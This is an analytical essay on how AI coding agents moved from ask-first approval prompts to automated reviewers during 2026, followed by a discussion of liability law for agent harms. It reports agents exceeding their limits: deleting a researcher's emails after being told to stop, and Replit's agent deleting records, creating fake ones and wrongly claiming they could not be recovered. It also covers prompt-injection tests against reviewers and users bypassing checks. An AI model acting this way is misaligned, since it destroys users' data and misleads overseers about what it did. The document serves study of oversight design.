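A firm could test for drift by mixing requests known to be dangerous into those its staff review and recording how many they stop. If staff stopped as many after a year of heavy use as in the first month, that would be strong evidence against drift at that firm, even if they overrode many other alerts. The same test would work for programmers who approve coding agents' actions, since a high approval rate alone could reflect either trust or habit.

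### Getting people to heed a check

Fixing a few bad rules can remove many false alarms. At the teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of severe alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of them. If most alerts for that combination are needless, a better rule for it would cut the total number of severe alerts almost in half.

Other false alarms there arose because the software ignored patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements, or treated prescriptions as overlapping when they were too far apart in time. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) identifies the same timing problem as a source of alert fatigue. A record that the patient has already taken the drug safely can help identify false allergy alerts.

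A hospital can also reserve its strongest alerts for the worst dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. Fewer than 3% of alerts were mandatory, which may partly explain why doctors tolerated them. The levels covered different kinds of mistake, so we can't tell from these figures how doctors would respond to the same alert at another level. The 52,146 reminders stopped so few prescriptions that the hospital could probably have dropped most of them.

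Of these measures, only Chrome's redesign has been tested in a controlled experiment. It made warnings harder to ignore but no more accurate. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a needless refusal does little harm, but it is riskier when the refusal blocks a drug that a patient needs urgently. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which reviews studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of these alerts on patients as unproven.

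In factories, the German respondents most often favored guards that can tell a person from a machine part or detect tampering (72.4%). Nearly as many (66.9%) chose a clear commitment from management. These percentages reflect opinions about what would work, not measured results.

Rasmussen advises showing people where the accident boundary lies and letting them practise working near it. He thought this might be safer and more efficient than demanding a very wide margin, which people under pressure will reduce unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to a fail-closed default. If a strict check flags 90% of dangerous actions but users indiscriminately override nine flags in ten, it stops 9% of those actions. A narrower check that flags only 60% stops 48% if it is right often enough that users override just one flag in five.

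## What became of ask-first defaults in AI coding agents?

At the start of 2026, the main coding agents asked their users before doing anything that might cause damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls that product's original default "purposefully conservative" because it required approval for every file edit and shell command. OpenAI's Codex let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asked only when an action reached outside it. By December, new Claude Code sessions normally started with an automated reviewer deciding whether to approve actions in the user's place, and three competing products offered one too.

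| 2026 | Product | What changed | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Auto mode launched as a research preview | Users who switched it on |
| April | Codex (OpenAI) | Auto-review launched | Users who chose it |
| 14 August | Claude Code | Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | New sessions, unless someone had set another default |
| October | GitHub Copilot | "Assisted permissions" became generally available | Users who selected it, or whose administrator did |
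| November | Kiro (Amazon) | "Approve for me" launched | Paying users who switched it on |

Only Anthropic made the reviewer its standard starting mode. GitHub lets company administrators choose Copilot's starting mode, and a session falls back on manual approval if that mode is unavailable (GitHub, 2026). Amazon left its version off by default (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Anthropic at first exempted enterprise customers, but recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Administrators can still set a different default.

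### How the reviewer works

Telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A separate reviewer gives more protection because the software holds the action until the reviewer decides whether to allow it.

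OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how approval works in Codex. The agent works inside its sandbox until it needs something outside, such as a new website or a file in another folder. The software then sends the reviewer the exact request, the user's messages and a record of what the agent has done. The reviewer can look up missing facts but can't change anything. It allows the action or refuses it with a reason, and after a refusal the agent must find a safer route or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

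OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for Codex, whose sandbox limits stay the same, but less so for Claude Code, whose auto mode also lets the agent edit project files that the old default would have held for approval. However, Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, whereas under the old default they could approve it with one careless click.

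The two companies also give their reviewers different information. The Codex reviewer receives the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic removes both so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action and hostile text on a web page can't reach the reviewer. When Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. A version given only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

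Products differ most in how they handle unclear requests. Copilot runs only requests its reviewer rates as clearly safe and sends the rest to the user, so it stays closest to the old ask-first default. Kiro runs safe requests, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user about those it can't classify. Claude Code mostly blocks and leaves the agent to look for another way.

### How users had been treating the prompts

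In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August its figure was 97%. Kiro's was 97.1% in a one-week sample of terminal sessions.

Approval rates this high are weak evidence of inattention by themselves, as are the rates at which doctors override drug alerts, because even an attentive user would approve nearly every prompt if dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests with care. But a plan gives users far more to disagree with than a command to run some tests does.

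Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In Kiro's sample, 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that trusts every tool. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

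*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users also allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

Some products also invite users to turn one approval into a standing rule. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people's decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running, and that people looked less closely under time pressure. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

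Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code later can catch a bad edit, but it may not reveal that a command leaked a password.

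Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have skewed the comparison if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve actions faster. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

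These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished implausibly fast. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also often sensible. Only 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools, so many respondents did distinguish between more and less dangerous requests.

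### Testing people against the reviewer

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Another 110 got past both. Having these testers check the commands the reviewer allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89% to only 89.6%.

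People also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason people approved these commands, since about five testers in six did so even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, misunderstood the command or seen no reason to care.

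That last possibility is the study's biggest weakness. The testers were working on strangers' code in an artificial setting, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Anthropic, which sells the winning reviewer, commissioned the study. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a reviewer whose known weakness is judging whether a user has agreed to something. Anthropic published only the catch rates from this experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the result should be read alongside the low false denial rate that Anthropic had measured on its own employees' work.

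People did much better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while those who had an automated reviewer handling some of the actions blocked 53.9%.

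Those misses came from the participants, who approved nearly half of the seven excessive actions even though the reviewer had referred all seven to them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules). When the assistant did ask, that group approved 67% of the excessive actions put to them, and it blocked less overall than either of the other groups. So people may like being asked even if it doesn't protect them much.

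Differences in the design of the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions warranted a closer look. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command hidden among many routine ones, often a long way into a session. Real coding is closer to Anthropic's test, although real programmers risk losing their own work.

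### What did fewer prompts gain?

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the drop in interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the old default, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so only three actions had to wait for a person.

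If each prompt takes half a minute, 720 of them take six hours. Suppose that one held action in 1,000 is dangerous and that people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. In those six hours they would stop about 0.1 dangerous actions, or one for roughly every 60 hours spent answering prompts. Someone who caught 90% would need about nine hours to stop one. For users who had stopped reading them, the prompts therefore took a lot of time and gave little protection, even before counting the hours agents sat idle waiting for an answer.

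Kiro's figures suggest a similar drop in interruptions. It used to prompt users before 15.8% of tool calls, or 1,580 in 10,000. During an internal trial of the new feature, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer, which passed roughly 2% of those to the user. That is about 60 interruptions per 10,000 actions, although the trial covered different users.

How much more work gets done is less clear. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a shared project).

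Auto mode probably didn't cause all of that 25% increase. Anthropic describes these developers as adopters, and people who choose a setting for long unattended runs are likely to be heavy users of agents already. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft that linked adopting two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's terminal agent, to a lasting rise in the number of changes developers merged. If auto mode's adopters were already shipping 15% more than their colleagues, the setting would account for only about a 9% gain. Pull request counts also don't measure the size or quality of the changes.

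Anthropic could have measured the effect better by comparing how Team and Enterprise customers' output changed around August 14, when the default switched automatically for Team customers only. This would have removed much of the bias from people choosing for themselves.

### Did OpenClaw force the change?

Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw, a free and far more permissive agent, became popular in early 2026. It connects a language model to a user's files, email and accounts. Goldman (2026) wrote in February that OpenClaw was showing "just how reckless AI agents can get" while attracting a devoted following. By May it had 3.2 million users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*.

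OpenClaw is close to the extreme case in the two-firm customer game. A volunteer project that gives its software away bears little of the harm the software does, so its borne share is probably near zero. Tech Policy Press notes that users have to take on more responsibility when they assemble an agent from separate parts.

Established companies reacted to OpenClaw. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that "every single company" needs an OpenClaw strategy. Nvidia released a set of services to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity presented its own agent as a safer alternative. Anthropic added a way to start tasks on a computer from a phone, since remote control was one of OpenClaw's two main attractions. It also announced scheduled tasks, which Willison named as the other.

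Other vendors mostly copied OpenClaw's capabilities, and several advertised stricter controls than OpenClaw's. There is little sign that OpenClaw changed their approval defaults. Anthropic launched auto mode within weeks of OpenClaw's rise, but presented it as a safer alternative to Claude Code's own option for skipping all checks. That option already let users run a permissive agent without leaving Claude Code.

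Anthropic and OpenAI later treated OpenClaw differently, which doesn't fit a simple race either. In April, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with it. OpenAI hired Steinberger and in May let OpenClaw's users connect their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted wider distribution, while Anthropic was protecting its margins. OpenClaw may have made the whole industry hurry, but there is only weak evidence that it led anyone to loosen permission checks.

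### Erosion, escape or a better check?

The sequence of releases looks like competition eroding ask-first defaults. Within eight months, four rivals had each found a way to stop asking for approval. The Kiro announcement quotes an Amazon employee who tried the new feature, which cut the approvals needed for a task from 15 to none, and said it "closes a major feature gap". "Gap" suggests a comparison with other products, but this is one colleague's praise, chosen for a launch post. Giri and Raina themselves cite user complaints and the number of sessions with checks switched off. The releases could also have come close together because models had become good enough to act as reviewers at about the same time.

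Competition has also pushed companies towards safety. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Anthropic published that result beside one for a rival, Codex with Auto-review, against which 5.83% of attempts succeeded. A company publishes such a comparison only if it thinks customers will choose an agent partly for its security.

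A comparison of the reviewers alone, though, favours OpenAI's. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer, and Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of those. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The difference between the two products came mainly from the underlying models. Anthropic acknowledges that the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

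There is a stronger case that ask-first defaults were abandoned because they had failed than that a working check was eroded. If a quarter of sessions had no checks, and people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the old default stopped only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had already begun building a substitute that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, Vorwerck reports. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks.

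But the companies had designed the prompts that wore people out. Requiring approval for every file edit is bound to produce mostly false alarms, and a reviewer is only one remedy. OpenAI's documentation advises customers who see too many reviews to widen the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder. In October, the same month that Copilot's reviewer reached everyone, GitHub (2026) made a local sandbox generally available for Copilot. The sandbox puts a firmer limit on what an approved command can touch, and companies can require it under policies that their developers can't weaken. Kiro offers a similar sandbox.

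Whether the new check is better than manual prompts depends on how carefully users review commands. If careful users caught 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else caught 13.6%, more than nine users in ten would have to be careful for manual prompts to match the reviewer's 89%. For the careful users, however, switching to the reviewer would raise the share of dangerous commands that get through from 5% to 11%. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Some customers follow that advice, including a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand.

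Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that a safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, some of the difference comes from the work itself. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind. If the system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the harmful sessions would number about 6 per 10,000 in manual mode and 7 per 10,000 in auto mode, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

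Another worry is that people will offset the safety gain by giving agents more to do, as Rasmussen observed in other kinds of work. By the testers' figures, the share of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86.4% to 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to offset the gain. If people instead catch about 60%, as in Yan's study, and the reviewer misses 17%, as it did on real cases at Anthropic, agents would have to attempt only about 2.4 times as many. A 25% rise in output would not offset even this smaller gain, but leaving several agents running every night might.

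Outside researchers have bypassed such reviewers in tests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its own is a guarantee. Willison accepts that a reviewer is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

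On balance, the 2026 changes probably made typical use safer, because the prompts they replaced stopped so little. Competition affected the timing and the marketing, but no major product responded by making "no checks" its default. However, any future weakening of the checks will be harder to notice. Users can see when a product stops asking for approval, while a company can loosen an automated reviewer by changing a few sentences in its instructions. OpenAI publishes the policy its reviewer follows, and Claude Code users can print the rules theirs applies. Rojas (2026) noted in late October, in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, that GitHub had published neither the rules Copilot's reviewer uses nor how often people later overrule it.

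## Can liability make the permissive firm pay?

When a company quietly loosens an automated reviewer, a judge may be the first outsider to examine the change, after somebody has suffered a loss. A court that makes the company pay raises s, the share of the harm that the company bears. In the two-firm customer game, fail-closed was the more profitable default once s passed 0.5, so liability has to make a permissive firm expect to pay for more than half of the harm it causes.

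### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Under the rule of negligence, which governs most accidents, a firm pays only if it was careless. The best-known test of carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge, the Anna C, that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge had broken loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak.

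Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution that would prevent it (B). The owner is careless if

B < PL

Hand put no figures into the formula. He accepted that the attendant must be free to go ashore at times and decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

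A firm choosing between reviewer settings makes the same comparison. If each false denial costs $5 and 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, Claude Code's fast filter and its looser full reviewer had the same expected cost when a missed harm cost about $3,900. If the average missed harm costs more than that, a firm that picks the looser setting is careless by Hand's test.

The burden should include the time users lose but, in principle, not the customers a cautious firm loses to a rival. Those customers' money goes to another firm, so society as a whole is no poorer. In the customer game, staying cautious beside a permissive rival costs a firm 200 in profit, none of which belongs in B. Even if a firm chose a fail-open default because competitors would otherwise have taken its business, that isn't a defence.

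The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) compares the two rules. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm pays both terms, so it chooses that level. Under negligence it pays nothing for accidents if it meets the court's standard and all of h if it falls short, so it meets the standard and spends no more on care. If the court sets the standard at the socially best level, both rules produce the same care.

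Negligence and strict liability differ in what the court needs to know. Under negligence, a court can't require a precaution it can't observe, so the firm has no legal reason to take it. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to take even these precautions, because it pays for the accidents that result from skipping them, whether or not anyone can identify the cause within the firm. A court could easily miss a few altered sentences in a reviewer's instructions, which is a strong argument for strict liability in this market.

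The rules also differ in how much they limit the use of a risky product. Even the best available reviewer misses some dangerous actions, and under negligence a firm that uses it pays nothing for the harm they cause. If customers then leave ten times as many agents running overnight, outsiders suffer roughly ten times the harm and the firm still pays nothing. Under strict liability, the agent's price would include the cost of that harm, so customers would use it less. Shavell developed this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

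American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Coding agents are now too common to qualify, however much damage they do. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to require that an activity be uncommon.

Neither rule has much effect if victims don't sue. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim 100 but a lawsuit would cost 200, so the victim never sues. The injurer therefore has no reason to spend 1 on a precaution that would cut the chance of the accident from certainty to 1 in 100. A credible threat of lawsuits would lower the total expected cost from 100 to 4, but no single victim gains by making that threat.

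Much of the harm that agents do may be too small to sue over, since an afternoon spent restoring files is not worth a lawyer's fee. If only one victim in four recovers the full loss, strict liability makes the firm pay a quarter of the harm it causes (s = 0.25), and both firms in the customer game still go fail-open. Courts could correct for this by awarding each victim who sues four times the loss. Shavell supports multiplying damages in this way where injurers often escape liability, but opposes it where they rarely do.

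### If every vendor is permissive

A firm accused of carelessness often replies that everyone else does the same. The leading answer to that defense comes from an earlier case about two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper. They were towing coal barges up the American coast in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow.

The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the evening forecast had predicted stronger winds. Four other tows had already sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs Montrose and Hooper went on because they had no working radio. The only radios aboard belonged to the crew. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, although a reliable set cost little.

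In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand ruled against the tugs. He accepted that ordinary practice is usually reasonable, but said that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

In the customer game, the outcome depends on whether courts treat common practice as reasonable. If they do, a lone permissive firm is careless and pays for all the harm it causes, so it earns 140 instead of the 500 it would earn by staying fail-closed. But if both firms are permissive, neither is careless, because permissiveness is then common practice. Each earns 500, and a firm that goes back to fail-closed alone earns 300. Both-closed and both-open are therefore each stable and equally profitable, but with both open, users and outsiders bear 800 in harm. If courts instead follow Hand and find fail-open careless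 even when both firms do it, two permissive firms earn 100 each and either would gain by going back to fail-closed.

The ruling is narrower than its most famous lines suggest. Hand pointed out that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, and that in such a case a court can simply say the cautious ones were right. A victim has a weaker case when every vendor is permissive, because nobody has shown that the precaution works or what it costs.

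AI agents are currently closer to the tugs. Codex runs inside a sandbox by default and Copilot sends unclear requests to the user, so someone harmed by an agent with neither safeguard could point to a rival that has one. A cautious firm therefore increases its permissive competitors' legal risk, even while it loses customers to them.

### A firm that cannot pay

A court can't collect more than a firm has. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $50 million, so it expects to pay only $50,000 a year. Its s is 0.05, even if every victim sues and wins. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

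Suppose a stricter check would cost the firm $200,000 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so society should want it. But under strict liability, the check would save the firm only $25,000, and the firm would have to be worth $400 million for the check to pay for itself.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability. If the courts require the check, a firm that installs it avoids all liability under negligence, rather than half of it, so a firm worth $200 million would comply. The $50 million firm would not install the check under either rule. The difference follows Shavell's general result that limited assets weaken negligence less than strict liability.

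The problem arises only with large losses. The same firm pays in full for a $50,000 deletion. If it expects to cause another $1 million of harm a year through small accidents, it pays $1.05 million of the $2 million total, so its overall s is 0.525. It might protect customers' files carefully while ignoring the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for far larger accidents than a start-up that builds on their models, but the severe harms described in their safety frameworks run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

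One remedy Shavell discusses is to make a richer party liable as well, such as the model's developer or a bank that deploys a start-up's agent. That party then has a reason to insist on better checks, although victims will sue more defendants and legal costs will rise. Another is a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm worth $50 million could probably pay a tax of $1 million a year, but someone would have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 risk before any accident. Compulsory insurance raises similar measurement problems.

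### The user who clicked approve

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) retells a well-known accident involving a coding agent from the software company Replit. An investor was using the agent to build a prototype on top of a database of contacts, and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake user records. When he asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said no.

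Suppose the Replit user had approved the deletion himself, in the last of 48 similar-looking prompts. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to respect stated limits more reliably. Replit, which deployed the agent, could have kept it away from real data. The user could have read the prompt. All three had a chance to prevent the loss, much as in the sinking of the barge Anna C, where Judge Learned Hand left the barge's owner and two other companies with a third of the damage each.

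Dividing liability among several parties can leave none of them with enough reason to prevent the loss. Suppose the expected loss is $500 per customer, and Replit could eliminate it by spending $200 per customer on a separate test database. If the law always charges each of three parties a third of the loss, the database saves Replit only $167, so Replit doesn't build it. A negligence rule avoids this in theory, because Replit owes the whole $500 if the other two have taken reasonable care and it hasn't, so it will spend the $200. In practice, the court would have to work out the right precaution for each party, and it may not understand how the agent works.

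Approval prompts complicate this because a firm can use them as evidence that the user accepted the risk. Suppose an agent would cause $1,000 of expected harm without prompts, and the firm would pay for all of it. If prompts stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, and courts assign 80% of the remaining blame to users who approved the commands, the expected harm falls to $864, but the firm's bill falls to $173. Of the $827 the firm saves, $136 comes from preventing harm and $691 from moving the cost to users, which gives it a strong reason to keep prompts that hardly anyone reads.

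Users know some things that the firm can't. Only the programmer knows whether "old branches" included the shared ones, so a clear question about that is a sensible precaution, and the programmer should bear some responsibility for the answer. But the firm designs the screen and knows that users approve about 97% of prompts. Huang's more basic objection is that users approve single operations, while the harm often comes from a sequence of them, so a record of 47 approvals may not show that anyone agreed to the result. On that view, an approval should count for more when the prompt describes the outcome than when it displays a command.

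### Europe's new directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive extends the existing liability rules for defective products to software, including AI systems. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It can also apply to older agents if an update substantially modifies them.

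*Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. The victim still has to show damage, a defect, and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, so the rule is milder than strict liability in Shavell's sense. Courts will have to decide how safe the public may expect an agent to be. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, which leaves less room for the comparison Hand made between tugs.

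Several provisions bear directly on fail-open defaults:

- Warnings can't make a defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes mistakes that people make through lack of concentration, which probably covers a good deal of careless clicking.
- A product that depends on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops. A guard that lets everything through whenever its server is unreachable would be an obvious candidate.
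- A court assessing a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, should consider whether it failed to do so. That could apply to a separately sold reviewer.

A manufacturer's liability for a defective agent stays the same if an attacker exploits a weakness in the agent or a careless user approves an action that injures somebody else. A court may reduce the payment only when the injured person was negligent. Manufacturers can't limit their liability to victims by contract, and countries can't cap it.

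The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless a country has removed that defence. A company that has published its reviewer's miss rate would find it hard to use this defence for ordinary misses.

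The weakness for present purposes is the list of losses that count. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Injures a visitor while controlling a household robot | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs, with no backup | Yes |
| Deletes branches that a company's programmers share | No, because the data has a professional use |
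| Buys an unwanted plane ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks a stranger's private records | Not by itself, though data protection law may |

Most of what coding and office agents can damage therefore falls outside the directive. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially. That exemption seems to cover volunteers who contribute to projects like OpenClaw, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises the difference between injuries and financial losses, and notes that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent. Liability for financial harm still depends mainly on contracts and national law.

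National governments have been slow to adopt the new rules. When Reed Smith reviewed their progress in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline. An EU directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does, so victims in the late countries may at first have to rely on the old rules.

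A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people recover some of the losses that the first leaves out. It would still have required fault, but would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to link a company's fault to what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that accidents involving agents have since revived the argument, including over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

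### Can a firm blame the agent?

Agency law makes people responsible for much of what their human agents do on their behalf. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that applying this law directly to AI is a mistake, because an AI agent is software and doesn't respond to penalties as an employee would. They instead use agency law as a list of harms that designers should prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests.

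Courts have been reluctant to let firms avoid liability by treating their software as a separate party. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that issues refunds itself.

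Developers may be liable alongside the firms that use their products. Also in 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty of care. Defendants may still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault lies with others, such as a user who approved the agent's action.

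### When liability makes firms too cautious

A firm that allows a harmful action may be sued, but a firm that refuses a harmless one rarely is. The law does compensate some people physically injured by a refusal, and it would make little difference that the product stopped instead of acting. But people usually lose too little time or money from a false denial to sue over it, so a firm that worries only about lawsuits will refuse too much.

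Uncertainty about the legal standard makes this worse. Suppose a firm takes exactly the right level of care, its agents still cause $10 million of harm a year, and a court has a 30% chance of mistakenly finding the firm careless. The firm expects to pay $3 million in damages. By refusing many more harmless actions, at a cost of $1 million, it could reduce the harm to $9.9 million and the chance of being found careless to 5%, which would lower its expected damages to about $500,000. The extra refusals would prevent only $100,000 of harm but save the firm about $1.5 million after their cost. Shavell shows that care tends to be excessive whenever a firm can cheaply protect itself against a court's mistakes.

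Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order needless tests to guard against lawsuits. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty can't sue for negligent care but relatives treated there can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The extra spending is wasteful, but smaller than complaints about lawsuits might suggest.

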